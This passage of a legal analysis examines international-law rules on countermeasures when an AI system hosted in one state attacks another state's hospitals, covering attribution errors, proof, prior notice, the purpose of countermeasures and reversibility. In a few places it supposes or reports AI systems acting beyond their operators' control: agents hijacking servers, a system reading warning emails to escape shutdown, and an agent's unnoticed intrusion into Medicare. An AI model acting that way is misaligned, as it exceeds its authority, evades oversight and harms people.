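V may have identified the wrong host state. It traces the commands reaching its hospitals to a server in H, but that server may only be relaying traffic from an AI system in T. Customers can also rent servers in several countries and quickly move their work between them. Recognizing the model does not tell V where it is running, because anyone with a copy of its weights can run it elsewhere. A company in H may have trained the model, while the copy attacking V was stolen and is running in T.

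V may also identify the right machine but blame the wrong actor. According to *Bumpy road to a meaningful international law of cyber attribution*, the most advanced states no longer have difficulty identifying the machines behind an intrusion, but identifying who is legally responsible remains hard. AI agents that use hijacked computers make this harder. If an agent takes over a server at H's health ministry and attacks from there, V's technical evidence will lead to an organ of H that is itself a victim. A UN expert group warned in 2015 that tracing an activity to a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

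An error about the actor does not always make the countermeasure unlawful. Suppose V believes that H's army ran the system, when a private company actually did. If H knew about the attack and did nothing, it may have breached its duty of due diligence. If it did, the objective test favors V because H committed a wrongful act. V's response would still have to be proportionate to H's failure to act, which may be a much smaller wrong than an attack by its army.

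H's knowledge is harder to establish from outside, because server logs do not show what officials had read. V cannot safely assume that the company running the system noticed the attack and told its regulator. In the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI discovered what its own agent had done only in a later review. A regulator may also have a safety report on a model without knowing that a customer has since modified the model or connected it to new tools.

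Finally, V may be right about the facts but wrong about the law. A tribunal might side with the governments that regard due diligence in cyberspace as voluntary. CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* also lists New Zealand among them. Or V may treat an intrusion as a breach of sovereignty when a tribunal would find a breach only if the intrusion caused damage. AI adds questions that no court has answered, such as how closely a state must supervise a company that trains powerful models. Milanovic's proposed excuse would not help V because it covers only mistakes of fact.

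### How sure a state must be, and what it must publish

The Articles on State Responsibility do not deal with evidence. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) describes four standards that international tribunals use. The lowest, prima facie evidence, is enough unless the other side rebuts it. The next, preponderance of evidence, requires one side's evidence to be more persuasive than the other's. Clear and convincing evidence must make a claim highly probable, and proof beyond reasonable doubt must leave no room for rational doubt. CCDCOE finds that tribunals dealing with state responsibility tend toward clear and convincing evidence. For charges of exceptional gravity, such as genocide, the International Court of Justice has asked for evidence that is "fully conclusive".

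No tribunal checks V's evidence before V acts, and the European and Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' group disagree about what the law requires at that stage. The European members think it sets no standard of proof outside court, so V bears the risk of being wrong. The Chinese members think V's evidence must reach some threshold, but they are unsure whether anyone can define it. Governments describe the required certainty in general terms. The Czech Republic asks for "sufficient certainty" and Germany for a "sufficient level of confidence". Estonia wants reasonable rather than absolute certainty, while Brazil insists that the difficulty of attribution does not justify a lower standard.

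Davis argues in *Who Did It?* that because the law tolerates no error in attribution, it in effect demands proof beyond reasonable doubt. This fairly describes the pressure on a cautious government, but the own-risk rule is not really a standard of proof. Whether V has met the requirement of a prior breach depends on whether it is right about H, not on the strength of its evidence.

V therefore has to consider how much damage it would need to repair if it were wrong. Chen and colleagues report that, on the prevailing view, a more severe response needs stronger proof. V could suspend a payment on evidence that would not justify disabling a data center, and it would need the strongest evidence before doing damage it could not reverse. The *Tallinn Manual* instead requires more confidence when the alleged breach is graver. For a state deciding what to do, the severity of the response is the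 more useful guide, because it determines what an innocent H would lose.

If the dispute reaches a court, V has to prove H's breach. Some scholars would reverse this burden in cyber cases, because the state where the computers are has better access to the evidence. That argument has some force when the records are in a data center in H, but Chen and colleagues do not find such a reversal in existing law. V can also lose because the tribunal has no power to examine H's conduct. In the Corn Products case, the tribunal could not decide whether the United States had broken the trade agreement first, because the United States was not a party to the proceedings. Mexico's defense failed on that ground as well.

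V does not have to publish its evidence. CCDCOE names eleven states that say so, including France, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. Norway says a detailed account might expose methods of detection, but it thinks the accused state should at least learn the grounds for the accusation. Russia says a state should not publicly blame another without supplying technical evidence, and a 2015 UN report said that accusations "should be substantiated". The Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' group warn that secrecy makes false accusations more likely. V may also lose its defense if it keeps its evidence secret, because a tribunal cannot rely on evidence that V refuses to show it.

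The search for evidence can be unlawful. If V breaks into H's networks to find out who ran the system, it may breach H's sovereignty before it has established any breach by H. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court of Justice condemned Britain's unauthorized minesweeping in Albanian waters but still relied on what the minesweepers had found. The European lawyers in Chen and colleagues' group similarly think that V would be responsible for the intrusion, but that a correct attribution would remain correct. Their Chinese colleagues think a state should not base countermeasures on evidence it obtained illegally.

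### What the mistaken state owes

Once it is clear that H breached no obligation, V must end the operation and make full reparation. It must restore the service if it can and pay for the remaining losses, which may include repair costs and the operator's lost profits. It may also owe H an apology. Article 39 could reduce what V owes, because reparation must take account of negligence by H or by anyone for whom H claims. If the company in H released its system carelessly, V could raise this against a claim for the company's losses, even though the carelessness was not attributable to H.

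V might still plead necessity if the operation was the only way to stop a grave attack from H's territory. The plea would not help if V had the wrong country, because disabling a harmless server would not stop the attack. Even if the plea succeeded, V might still have to compensate H for the damage.

If V has no excuse, H becomes the injured state and may take countermeasures against V, under the same conditions that V should have met. H could freeze V's assets or suspend a treaty obligation until V complies. V may not retaliate against a lawful countermeasure, because such a measure is not a wrongful act. But if V still believes its original accusation, it may regard H's response as a second breach and retaliate anyway.

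V's stopping the operation does not by itself end H's right to take countermeasures, since a state may also take them to obtain reparation. But the Commission thought it highly unlikely that countermeasures would be justified against a state that had stopped and offered compensation, only because it had not apologized. If V discovers its mistake, it can therefore remove most of H's grounds for countermeasures by restoring the service and offering compensation.

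## Warning the host state before acting

V could catch many of these mistakes by contacting H before acting, and Article 52 of the Articles on State Responsibility requires it to do so. V must first call on H to stop the breach and repair the harm. It must then notify H of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate, unless the matter is too urgent. If the breach later stops and a court takes up the dispute, V must suspend its measures. A week's delay, which seldom matters in a dispute over landing rights, matters a great deal when an AI system is disabling hospitals and its operator could copy the model weights to another country within hours.

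### The call to stop the breach

Courts have long required a demand before a countermeasure, from the *Naulilaa* tribunal to the International Court of Justice in the Danube dam case. In 1992 Gaetano Arangio-Ruiz, who was leading the International Law Commission's work on the topic, reported that states had nearly always made a demand first, even in urgent cases. According to Dias, the exceptions Arangio-Ruiz found, such as sudden asset freezes, came in open disputes where the two sides had already exchanged accusations. The requirement also follows from the purpose of countermeasures. H may not know that it is breaking the law, and if it would have stopped when asked, V had no need to coerce it.

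The call involves few formalities. The International Law Commission (2007) notes that it need not be in writing, and cites a dispute between Nauru and Australia over mined-out phosphate land. Australia argued that Nauru had waited too long to bring its claim. The International Court of Justice found it sufficient that Australia had known of the claim, even though part of the evidence for this was press reports of a speech by Nauru's president. Dias adds that a general condemnation or an earlier protest against a continuing breach may be enough, provided it covers the wrongful act at issue. A UN resolution urging all states to control dangerous AI systems would therefore be a poor substitute for a call about the specific attack.

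V may specify what H should do to end the breach and what form reparation should take, but H only has to meet its legal obligations. If V demands that H close the whole data center, and H instead has the company disconnect the one system, V cannot treat that as a refusal once the attack stops. V should also avoid asking for too little. Russia repeatedly demanded that Turkey repay the capital of a loan, without mentioning interest. After Turkey paid, a tribunal held that Russia had abandoned its claim to the interest.

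### Notice and an offer to negotiate

V makes a demand in the call and announces its decision in the notice, which gives H one more chance to reconsider. V need not name the measure it has chosen, although Chen and colleagues think a specific threat may work better. V may send the call and the notice together, because the Commission set no interval between them.

States accept a duty to notify the host state and offer to negotiate less readily than a duty to call on it to meet its obligations. While the International Law Commission was drafting the Articles on State Responsibility, Ireland, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that rejected a strict duty to notify and negotiate before taking countermeasures. Some objectors wanted to be able to act quickly and covertly. Others feared that a compulsory offer to negotiate would limit a state's choice among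 peaceful ways of settling a dispute.

Dias doubts that the provision entirely reflects custom, and finds nothing in the cases to show that the notice and the offer to negotiate must always come before the countermeasure. The Commission's text is not quite consistent on this. Article 52 uses the word "before", while the introduction to the chapter on *Countermeasures* requires an offer to negotiate to accompany them. Dias would keep prior notice as the general rule, but would let a state skip it, even when nothing is urgent, if a warning would defeat the purpose and the two sides could still settle afterward.

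The Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' group want a stricter rule that would require V to seek a settlement in all circumstances, since negotiation is simple and always available. But V would not have to wait for the talks to fail, because a state may take countermeasures while negotiations continue.

### Urgent countermeasures

Article 52(2) allows V to take urgent countermeasures without giving notice or offering to negotiate if they are necessary to preserve its rights. The International Law Commission had in mind a wrongdoing state that can move its money out of the injured state's banks so quickly that a warning would leave nothing to freeze. V's rights here therefore include its right to take countermeasures. The Commission's examples of suitable measures are temporary asset freezes and stay orders, which keep things as they are until the two sides can deal with the dispute.

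A measure is urgent if waiting would cause V a loss it could not recover. If the AI system is encrypting more patient records every minute, or V can see the operator copying the weights to another country, even a short delay may be too long. If the attack ended last week and V wants compensation, or if V plans to withhold a payment due next month, V loses nothing by giving a day's notice, even if surprise would be more convenient. V also has to justify each measure separately, so an attack that justifies interrupting the system at once does not justify suspending a fishing agreement without notice.

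Some governments would also skip the notice to protect secret methods. That fits Article 52(2) if H could use the warning to block the operation, but fits poorly if V only wants to save the technique for use against another state, because that does not preserve any right in the dispute with H. V can also reveal little by giving notice without naming the measure.

The Chinese lawyers in Chen and colleagues' group add that H must be able to perceive a countermeasure to respond by complying. If H thinks its servers have failed, it has no reason to change its conduct. The Chinese lawyers therefore think V should notify H during an urgent countermeasure or promptly afterward. Their European colleagues also expect V to notify H afterward, and to end the measure once the urgency has passed.

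The wording of Article 52(2) does not excuse V from first making its demand to the host state. Both halves of the group and Dias read it that way, but Dias lists five governments that would waive even the demand in exceptional cases: the United States, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Italy and Costa Rica. They worry about attacks that a state can stop only by disabling the source immediately. The disagreement may be small in practice, because a state can make its demand by phone, and an earlier draft of Article 52 would have let it act immediately afterwards in an urgent case.

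### National positions on notice

CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* reproduces national positions published up to the first half of 2024. Of the positions that discuss notice, none treats it as always necessary.

| State and date | General rule | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | Inform the responsible state first | In certain circumstances, to protect its rights |
| Netherlands (2019) | Notify first | Immediate action needed to enforce rights and prevent further damage |
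| Finland (2020) | Follow the customary procedure | Some requirements may need adjusting |
| Israel (2020) | No absolute duty to notify | None needed |
| Italy (2021) | Call and notify | Immediate action needed |
| Norway (2021) | Notify of the breach, the grounds for attribution and the planned countermeasures | Notice might expose sensitive methods or make the measure ineffective |
| Switzerland (2021) | Call and announce the measures | Immediate response needed |
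| United Kingdom (2021) | No duty to call or notify in all circumstances | Acting without notice must be necessary and proportionate |
| United States (2021) | Call first | Urgent countermeasures |
| Canada (2022) | State practice still has to define the scope of notice | Left open |
| Sweden (2022) | Notify first | Urgent measures |
| Costa Rica (2023) | Call, notify and offer to negotiate | Any of these steps would defeat the purpose |
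| Denmark (2023) | Notify first | Not always feasible in cyberspace |
| Austria (2024) | Call and notify | Urgent measures, for the notice only |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Call, notify and offer to negotiate | Urgent measures, for the notice only |

The United Kingdom has widened the exceptions it claims to the duty to warn. In 2018 it denied that it always had to give notice when answering a covert cyber intrusion. In 2021 it also denied that it always had to first call on the other state to meet its obligations, and it extended the exception to any countermeasure that depends on covert capabilities. The United States has moved in the same direction. In 2016 it described such a call as generally necessary. In 2020 the Pentagon's top lawyer observed that states disagreed about notice, and in 2021 the government recognized an exception for urgent cases.

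Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea also released positions on cyber law in 2025, according to CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks*. *Colombia's National Position on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2025) holds that states in a dispute that may endanger peace must first seek a peaceful settlement, but does not treat this obligation as absolute.

Most governments that have addressed the question accept notice as the normal rule but differ over the exceptions. Urgency has far more support than secrecy as a ground for an exception.

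### Whether a warning would let the system escape

The main objection to any warning is that the other side can use it to prepare. Israel argued in 2020 that events in cyberspace move fast and that a state expecting a countermeasure may thwart it. The problem could be worse with AI. Given a few hours, an operator could copy the weights abroad, delete the logs or move the system to rented servers elsewhere. A system acting outside the operator's control might also read the warning if it has access to the operator's email.

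But H can often do what V cannot, because its police can enter the data center, disconnect the system, seize the logs and look for copies without breaching anyone's sovereignty. V loses that possibility if it never asks H to act.

V may also have no right to act until it has told H about the attack. Due diligence covers only known harm, so H is not yet in breach if a private company runs the system and H's officials have not heard of the attack. A warning from V gives them that knowledge. If H's own army runs the system, however, H is in breach even before V warns it.

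However, one message may not be enough. Article 52 describes a call on a state that is already responsible for a breach. If H first learns of the attack from V, H can be in breach only after it has had a reasonable time to act and has not acted. V would be safer sending a second, short message at that point, demanding that H stop the breach and make reparation.

This does not remove the risk of copying. V can reduce it by contacting a few officials through a channel that neither the company nor the system can read, and by asking H to cut the connection before telling the operator. V may fear that H would warn the operator on purpose, perhaps because H's security service is a customer. If V can show that the service already knew of the attack, H's duty to act began before V contacted it, and V has less reason to give H more time.

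### H and V by the hour

International law does not specify how many hours a state must wait between warning the host state (H) and acting. The timetable below assumes that a private company runs the system, that H did not know about the attack, and that H has a cybersecurity agency staffed around the clock.

| Hour | What happens | Legal basis or effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The attack begins. V isolates its hospital networks and blocks traffic from the data center. | V is acting on its own territory and needs no excuse. |
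| 2 | V phones H's foreign ministry and cybersecurity agency, follows up in writing and asks for action by hour 8. | H now knows. |
| 2 to 8 | V waits for H. It contacts the company, offers technicians and may recall its ambassador. | These steps are lawful, but V may not yet take countermeasures. |
| 8 | H has done nothing. V sends a second message demanding that H stop the breach and make reparation. | V has made the call under Article 52. |
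| Just after 8 | If hospitals are still failing, V takes a temporary measure to interrupt the attack and then notifies H. | The exception for urgent countermeasures applies. |
| 8 to 32 | If V has contained the attack, it gives notice of countermeasures, offers to negotiate and waits a day for an answer. | The ordinary procedure applies. |

The message at hour 2 has to be detailed enough for H to act on. V should describe the harm, identify the data center, and give the network addresses, account names and times that would help H's engineers find the system. V should ask H to disconnect the system, prevent anyone from copying it and preserve the logs. V should also reserve its claim to compensation and name a contact who can answer questions at any hour. V needs to confirm that someone has read the message, since OpenAI's email about the Medicare intrusion went unread until the following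 afternoon.

The six-hour deadline is based on a judgment about what H can do. It may be generous if V has already identified the machine and H only has to phone the data center. A state with few technical staff would need longer. V should be able to explain its deadline to a tribunal later.

H's answer may change the plan. If H replies at hour 5 that it has ordered the company to disconnect the system, V cannot declare a breach at hour 8 just because the attack continues, since due diligence requires reasonable effort, not success. If H says the server is only relaying traffic from another country, V has to check that before doing anything else. But if H's regulator already knew of the attack and had failed to act, V could make its call at hour 2 and take an urgent countermeasure minutes later.

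The case is hardest when patients may die before hour 8 and H has only just learned of the attack. V still has no right to take countermeasures. It can ask H to consent to an operation on H's territory or, if H does not consent, plead necessity.

While V waits, it may not freeze H's state assets or use the law of countermeasures to justify breaking into H's networks. Under Germany's 2021 position, a state may explore another's networks to plan a countermeasure only if the exploration itself meets the conditions for a countermeasure, including a prior breach.

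### Suspending and ending countermeasures

Suppose H disconnects the system at hour 20 and the attack stops. V must end the measure that was interrupting the attack, because that measure no longer serves a purpose. H still owes reparation for its own failure to act, and V may take another countermeasure to obtain it. V can no longer cite the urgency of the attack, so it would normally have to give notice and offer to negotiate before taking that countermeasure.

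Article 52(3) requires V to suspend its countermeasures if the breach has stopped and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both states. The Commission reasoned that V can then ask the court for provisional measures, which are temporary orders protecting its rights until judgment. The tribunal must already exist and be able to act, so an arbitration whose arbitrators have not yet been appointed does not count. A debate in the UN Security Council does not count either, because the Council is a political body. If one of V's companies has brought its own arbitration against H, V does not automatically have to suspend its countermeasures, but the Commission thought they would be justified only in exceptional cases.

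V has to suspend its countermeasures "without undue delay", which gives it some time to make the arrangements. It may resume them if H refuses to appear, ignores a provisional order or rejects the final judgment, so H cannot use the proceedings to stall. According to Dias, most states and scholars accept the duty to suspend when both conditions hold. The United States' 2021 position goes further, requiring suspension once the wrongful act has ceased, without mentioning a tribunal. Taken literally, that would stop V from using countermeasures to obtain compensation.

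Under Article 53, V must end its countermeasures for good once H has stopped the breach and made reparation. This rule is uncontroversial. V must also remove any hidden access it has gained to H's systems, because it no longer has an excuse for keeping it. It also cannot leave dormant code in the data center for use if the system attacks again. Austria stated in its 2024 position that the law of state responsibility cannot justify planting such "logic bombs" before a wrongful act has occurred.

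## Pressing the host state to act or stopping the AI system directly

While the AI system is attacking its hospitals, V wants it switched off and may not care who does it. But Article 49 permits countermeasures only "in order to induce that State to comply" with the obligations that follow from a breach. As Dias lists them, H has to end the breach, promise not to repeat it if the circumstances call for a promise, and repair the injury. These are all things for H to do, so it is unclear whether V may itself stop the system or may only press H to stop it.

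On the narrow reading, V may use countermeasures only to pressure H, by withholding or disrupting something H values until H decides to comply. To end the harm directly, V needs H's consent or must plead necessity. On the wide reading, an operation that ends the breach also achieves compliance, so V may disable the system directly if the operation meets the other conditions for a countermeasure.

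The difference matters most when the harm is serious but not catastrophic. Failing hospitals would probably be a grave enough peril for V to plead necessity, provided V's act did not seriously impair an essential interest of H. If the system were copying V's tax records instead, V might be unable to plead necessity, and on the narrow reading it could only press H to act while the copying continued.

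### Arguments for the two readings

The narrow reading stays close to the text, which contains the word "only" and refers to inducing a state rather than replacing it. In the Danube dam case, the International Court of Justice also described inducement as the purpose of a countermeasure, though it did not apply this condition. The tribunal in the 1978 airline dispute wrote that countermeasures should be "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party". A state that breaks into a foreign data center and turns off a machine relies on weak security rather than on the host state's judgment, and it does police work on another state's territory without permission.

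Few writers call direct action unlawful. Margulies (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities Below and Above the Use of Force Threshold*, writes that countermeasures should center on persuading the responsible state to comply. But he also wants injured states to be able to answer attacks with software that acts within seconds, without prior human approval. Persuasion can hardly work that fast, so he probably does not mean to exclude direct action. The Chinese members of Chen and colleagues' group come closer to the narrow reading when they insist that H must be able to perceive a countermeasure. That requirement makes much more sense if a countermeasure works by influencing H's decision than if V may switch the system off itself.

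Dias makes the fullest case for the wide reading. She argues that "to induce" can include obtaining or securing compliance, and points out that several governments used such words in their comments on the drafts. The International Law Commission itself, in a definition CCDCOE quotes, wrote that states take countermeasures to "procure" cessation and reparation. According to Dias, the Commission's reports also treated direct and indirect measures as equivalent. Some governments saw this as the reason the Commission had to drop a separate category of "interim measures of protection", urgent steps a state could take without giving notice or offering to negotiate.

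Dias also sees little difference between coercing a state directly and coercing it indirectly. This is her weakest point, because a state under pressure can still choose how to respond, and disabling its server removes that choice. She is more convincing in observing that many measures do both. If V freezes money that H is using to pay for the attack, this pressures H and also helps to stop the attack. A rule that allowed the first effect but prohibited the second would be very hard to apply.

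Rule 21 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, which covers the purpose of countermeasures, does not settle whether they may stop an AI system directly or only press the host state to act. It allows countermeasures only to "induce" the responsible state to comply, which fits either reading.

### The purpose in national positions

Governments describe the purpose in different words. The table uses the national positions collected in *Countermeasures*.

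| State and date | Purpose of countermeasures | Example of direct action |
|---|---|---|
| France (2019) | To "protect its interests" and induce compliance | None given |
| Netherlands (2019) | No general statement | Shutting down systems that another state is using for a cyberattack |
| Australia (2020) | To "secure cessation of, or reparation for" the unlawful conduct | None given |
| Germany (2021) | "To induce that State to comply with its obligations" | None given |
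| Norway (2021) | "To induce a State to cease an internationally wrongful act" or resume compliance | Disrupting an aggressor's ability to interfere in an election |
| Switzerland (2021) | "Prompting the state concerned to cease its conduct" or make reparation | Blocking the foreign computer system behind the incident |
| United States (2021) | "To induce the State to return to compliance" | None given |
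| Canada (2022) | "Only to induce compliance" | None given |
| United Kingdom (2022) | "To stop the offending behaviour and ensure reparation" | None given |
| Denmark (2023) | "Compelling the offending State to change its behaviour" | None given |

The verb a government uses does not reliably show whether it accepts direct action. Norway allows countermeasures only to induce a state to comply, but its example is an operation that takes away the attacker's ability to continue, so it evidently regards disruption as a form of inducement. Switzerland also uses the language of prompting while permitting a state to block the offending computer. None of the positions in the collection expressly rules out direct action, so the wide reading has better support among governments, though only three of them give a clear example.

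However, these examples mostly concern attacks by states. The Dutch example involves systems that "another state" is using, and the Norwegian example involves an "aggressor State". Denmark comes closest to addressing the case of a private AI company. It says that countermeasures must target the responsible state or those acting for it, and that this does not necessarily exclude action against a non-state actor, but it does not say when such action would be lawful.

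### Whether cyberspace has its own rules

Some lawyers think states are developing a lex specialis for cyber operations, meaning special rules that displace the general rules on the same matter. In *Defend Forward and Cyber Countermeasures* (2020), Deeks argued that the United States and several allies had begun to shape such rules, because parts of the general law work badly in cyberspace. Her paper is about Defend Forward, an American military strategy of disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source.

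Under the rules Deeks describes, states would have to give less warning and might act for an ally that lacks the skills to respond. Some commentators would let states act before an imminent breach, by analogy with self-defense, although Deeks knew of no government that had openly claimed a right to do so.

Deeks finds no change in the purpose requirement, and her main example relies on indirect pressure. In it, Russian military intelligence plants malware in the voter rolls of twenty counties in North Carolina, and 20,000 people cannot vote. In response, the United States temporarily disables a server that handles the Russian Foreign Ministry's communications. This does not clean the voter rolls, but it gives Russia a reason to stop. She proposes that the United States announce in advance that it will answer election interference with countermeasures. She would also have it explain the operation's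 purpose to Russia soon afterward, because Russia might otherwise see only an unprovoked attack.

Deeks concluded that there was too little practice and opinio juris for the new rules to count as custom. Later statements by states have not changed this for most of the rules. Germany held in 2021 that countermeasures in cyberspace are generally subject to the same conditions as elsewhere, and Austria rejected preventive cyber measures in 2024. Delerue counted only six states that, by February 2025, clearly supported any form of countermeasure by a non-injured state, such as an ally of the injured state. Governments have moved furthest towards accepting the new rules on notice.

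Dias thinks the general rules are flexible enough to allow covert, rapid and direct responses, which seems right on the question of purpose. If Article 49 already permits direct action, V needs no special cyber rule to disable the AI system. A cyber rule might also not cover some dangerous AI systems, such as one that helps a group make a pathogen.

Looser rules would also leave the problem of proof unsolved. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2020 that the military often has to respond before it can tell whether an act was unlawful and which state was behind it. He said countermeasures are unavailable in those cases.

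### A host state that has only failed to act

The wide reading works best when H's own army runs the AI system. The attack itself is then H's breach, so stopping it ends the breach. If a private company runs the system, H's breach is failing to take reasonable steps after it learned of the attack. V cannot take those steps for H, and disabling the company's server does not make H's regulator act.

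V could answer that due diligence exists to prevent harm to other states, and that H has nothing left to prevent once the system is off. On this view, V has ended the breach, and H owes only reparation for the time it did nothing. The argument is sound if the system can never be restarted. It is much weaker if the company has a copy of the weights and can restart the system, because H then still has to act and V's operation has not made it do so.

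V can close much of this gap in how it designs the operation. It could interrupt the system for a limited time, tell H that it has done so, and offer to withdraw once H has secured the weights and ordered the company to keep the system offline. The interruption would protect the hospitals, and H would have specific demands to comply with. A secret and permanent shutdown would be much harder to defend as a countermeasure against H, because V would not be asking H to do anything.

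The purpose also determines when V has to stop. If V's only aim is to end the attack, it must withdraw when the attack ends, even if H has done nothing to prevent another. If V's aim is to make H exercise due diligence, it may continue until H takes reasonable steps. It must then stop even if those steps fail, since due diligence does not require success. To continue after that, V would need either H's consent, which a cooperative government might well give, or a plea of necessity.

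### The enabling state

CCDCOE's *Scenario 06* applies the law to a state that has only failed to act. State A has advanced cyber capabilities, and several governments complain that it ignores their requests for help. A cyber operation from A's territory then apparently causes a fault in an airport's air traffic control system, and an aircraft crashes in state B, with scores of casualties. B asks A for information about the attackers, an investigation and the immediate shutdown of the servers controlling the operation. Several days later, B says publicly that it has had no answer. A replies that it attends to all reasonable requests and that its law does not let it intervene in privately owned infrastructure. A week later, a flood of traffic overwhelms hundreds of A's government servers, and people in A can no longer use electronic prescriptions, file tax returns online or buy electronic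 tickets for public transport.

CCDCOE treats due diligence as binding and concludes that A breached it. A probably knew of the operation by the time B asked for help, and A's domestic law does not excuse the breach. The analysis assumes that B sent the traffic and that doing so would normally be unlawful. B could then take countermeasures for as long as A took no steps against the attackers, and the public statement by B's foreign ministry could serve as the required demand. The effects of sending such traffic are usually reversible. CCDCOE does not settle whether B's response was proportionate. B can point to the danger of another crash, but the services it disrupted were unrelated to A's failure.

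CCDCOE requires B to act only to induce A to comply. If A supplies the information B requested, B has to stop. That seems too generous to A, because B also asked it to shut down the servers. If A handed over some names but left the servers running, it would still be failing to prevent a known danger.

B's operation satisfies even the narrow reading, because it only puts pressure on A's government and does not affect the attackers. Disabling the attackers' servers instead would have reduced the danger without depriving A's patients of their prescriptions, yet the narrow reading would prohibit it. A rule that allows harm to the public in A but not to the attackers is hard to justify. The wide reading is better because it avoids this result and has support among governments. However, no court has confirmed it, let alone for a breach of due diligence.

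### Disabling the data center or freezing assets

Suppose V is choosing between disabling the data center with a cyber operation and freezing money that H's government keeps in V's banks. The money has no connection with the AI system. The table covers only the purpose requirement, assuming that V meets the other conditions.

| Measure | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling the data center when H's army runs the system | Fails, unless the outage gives H a reason to call off the attack | Passes, because stopping the system ends H's breach |
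| Disabling the data center when a private company runs the system and H has failed to act | Fails, unless the outage puts pressure on H's government | Probably passes if V also presses H to take over |
| Freezing H's unrelated assets | Passes if V will release them once H complies | Passes on the same condition |

The freeze is legally safer but less useful in the first hours. H's government may take days to decide to act to get its money back, and the system can keep attacking hospitals in the meantime. A freeze is better suited to helping V obtain compensation after the attack is over.

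Disabling the data center stops the AI system at once, but on the narrow reading V would have to explain how the outage is meant to influence H. Oddly, V could explain this more easily if it shut down the whole building, because that would disrupt H's banks, which would then complain to their government. On the wide reading, V doesn't need to disrupt the banks and can disable only the machines that run the AI system.

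V could also use both measures for different ends, interrupting the system during the emergency and freezing assets until H pays compensation.

### Punishment and deterrence

Neither reading allows V to punish H. In their national positions, Canada, Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Finland and Norway all say so. Dias finds general agreement on this but concedes that retaliation can be hard to distinguish from enforcement in practice.

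A tribunal may examine whether a state's claimed purpose was its real one. Archer Daniels Midland, another American company, brought a case over the same Mexican soft drink tax that Corn Products International challenged. Mexico argued in 2007 that the tax was a countermeasure against the United States, but the tribunal rejected the argument because Mexico had not imposed the tax to make the United States comply. V's officials should therefore expect a tribunal to read their speeches and internal memos. If V never told H what to do, or kept its measure in place after H had done it, the tribunal would have good reason to find that V was punishing H.

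Anger alone should not make a countermeasure unlawful. Most governments whose hospitals have come under attack will be angry, and a measure can still serve its proper purpose if V ties it to a demand that H can meet.

Deterrence is less clear-cut, because any effective countermeasure may discourage future breaches, which Deeks counts among the benefits of the law. But a state may not take a countermeasure simply to set an example. If H has stopped the attack and paid compensation, V cannot keep H's money frozen to warn other governments that host AI companies.

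V may lawfully use pressure to influence H's future conduct in two situations. The first is a series of attacks. If the company's system has attacked V four times in a year and H has ignored every complaint, V may keep up the pressure between attacks to make H end the pattern. Deeks accepts this, and the United Kingdom said in 2021 that a pattern of cyber activities might together amount to a wrongful act. The second is a demand for assurances that the breach will not happen again, which H owes if the circumstances require them. For example, V could ask H to commit to inspecting the company. According to Dias, the International Law Commission left the use of countermeasures to obtain such assurances to the test of proportionality.

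Poland's 2022 position goes a little further and includes persuading a state "against further violations" among the aims of countermeasures. That aim is compatible with Article 49 if it refers to a state that has already committed a breach and still owes assurances. It would not justify action against a state that might later commit its first breach.

Weakening a rival is not a lawful aim either. Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, discuss sabotage meant to offset China's advantage in data. Even if China had breached an obligation to the United States, sabotage with that aim would not be a countermeasure, because China could not end it by complying with the law.

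## Reversible effects, proportion and the destruction of model weights or hardware

A countermeasure with a proper purpose can still do damage that outlasts the dispute. Article 49(3) of the Articles on State Responsibility requires the injured state to act, "as far as possible", in a way that lets it resume performing the obligation it has suspended. Article 51 separately requires the countermeasure to be proportionate to the injury. V could satisfy either rule and break the other. Shutting down H's banks for a week would be largely reversible but probably disproportionate. Deleting the only copy of an AI model would be irreversible, even though it might be proportionate to a grave attack.

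### What V has to be able to undo

Read literally, Article 49(3) is about resuming the obligation, not reversing the damage. If V suspends an air traffic agreement, it can let H's planes land again next month. Some obligations cannot be usefully resumed. The International Law Commission gives the example of a duty to notify another state of an activity, which has no value once the activity has taken place.

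The literal reading would rule out almost no operations against a data center, because V's obligation is to leave computers in H alone. V could resume honoring that obligation the day after burning out every chip in the building.

In its commentary in *Countermeasures*, the Commission therefore goes further and asks states to choose measures with reversible effects. It warns that irreparable damage could amount to punishment. This wider reading better fits the purpose of countermeasures, because H has a reason to comply if it will get its data center back, but H cannot regain a model or chip that is permanently destroyed.

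The words "as far as possible" soften the rule in two ways. First, V does not have to reverse every effect. As Dias points out, even suspending an aviation agreement may cost airlines revenue that they never recover. Second, V has to prefer a reversible measure only if it has one that is lawful and effective. Dias adds that V need not look for the most reversible measure.

Lawyers have debated these limits over Russian state assets since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Some say governments may freeze the assets but not confiscate them, because confiscation is irreversible. Dias replies that a government can return goods or repay cash, though she cautions that measures that are hard to reverse can easily become punishment. She notes that critics might make the same objection to a cyber operation that permanently destroys property. Her reply applies fairly well to chips, which V could replace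 with equivalent ones, but poorly to model weights that exist nowhere else.

### The diversion of the Danube

The leading case on both limits is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, which concerned a dam project on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run a joint system of dams and locks. Hungary suspended its work at Nagymaros in May 1989 and later abandoned it, citing dangers to the environment and to Budapest's drinking water. By then the works at Gabčíkovo, on the Czechoslovak side, were well advanced.

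Czechoslovakia repeatedly asked Hungary to resume work. In October 1989 it warned that it would otherwise start a provisional project of its own, and by September 1990 a Bratislava firm had defined seven alternatives. Only one, Variant C, needed no Hungarian cooperation, because it involved a dam at Čunovo, where both banks of the Danube were Czechoslovak. In October 1992 workers closed the riverbed there with stones and concrete, and sent 80 to 90 percent of the river's water into the canal that fed the Gabčíkovo power plant.

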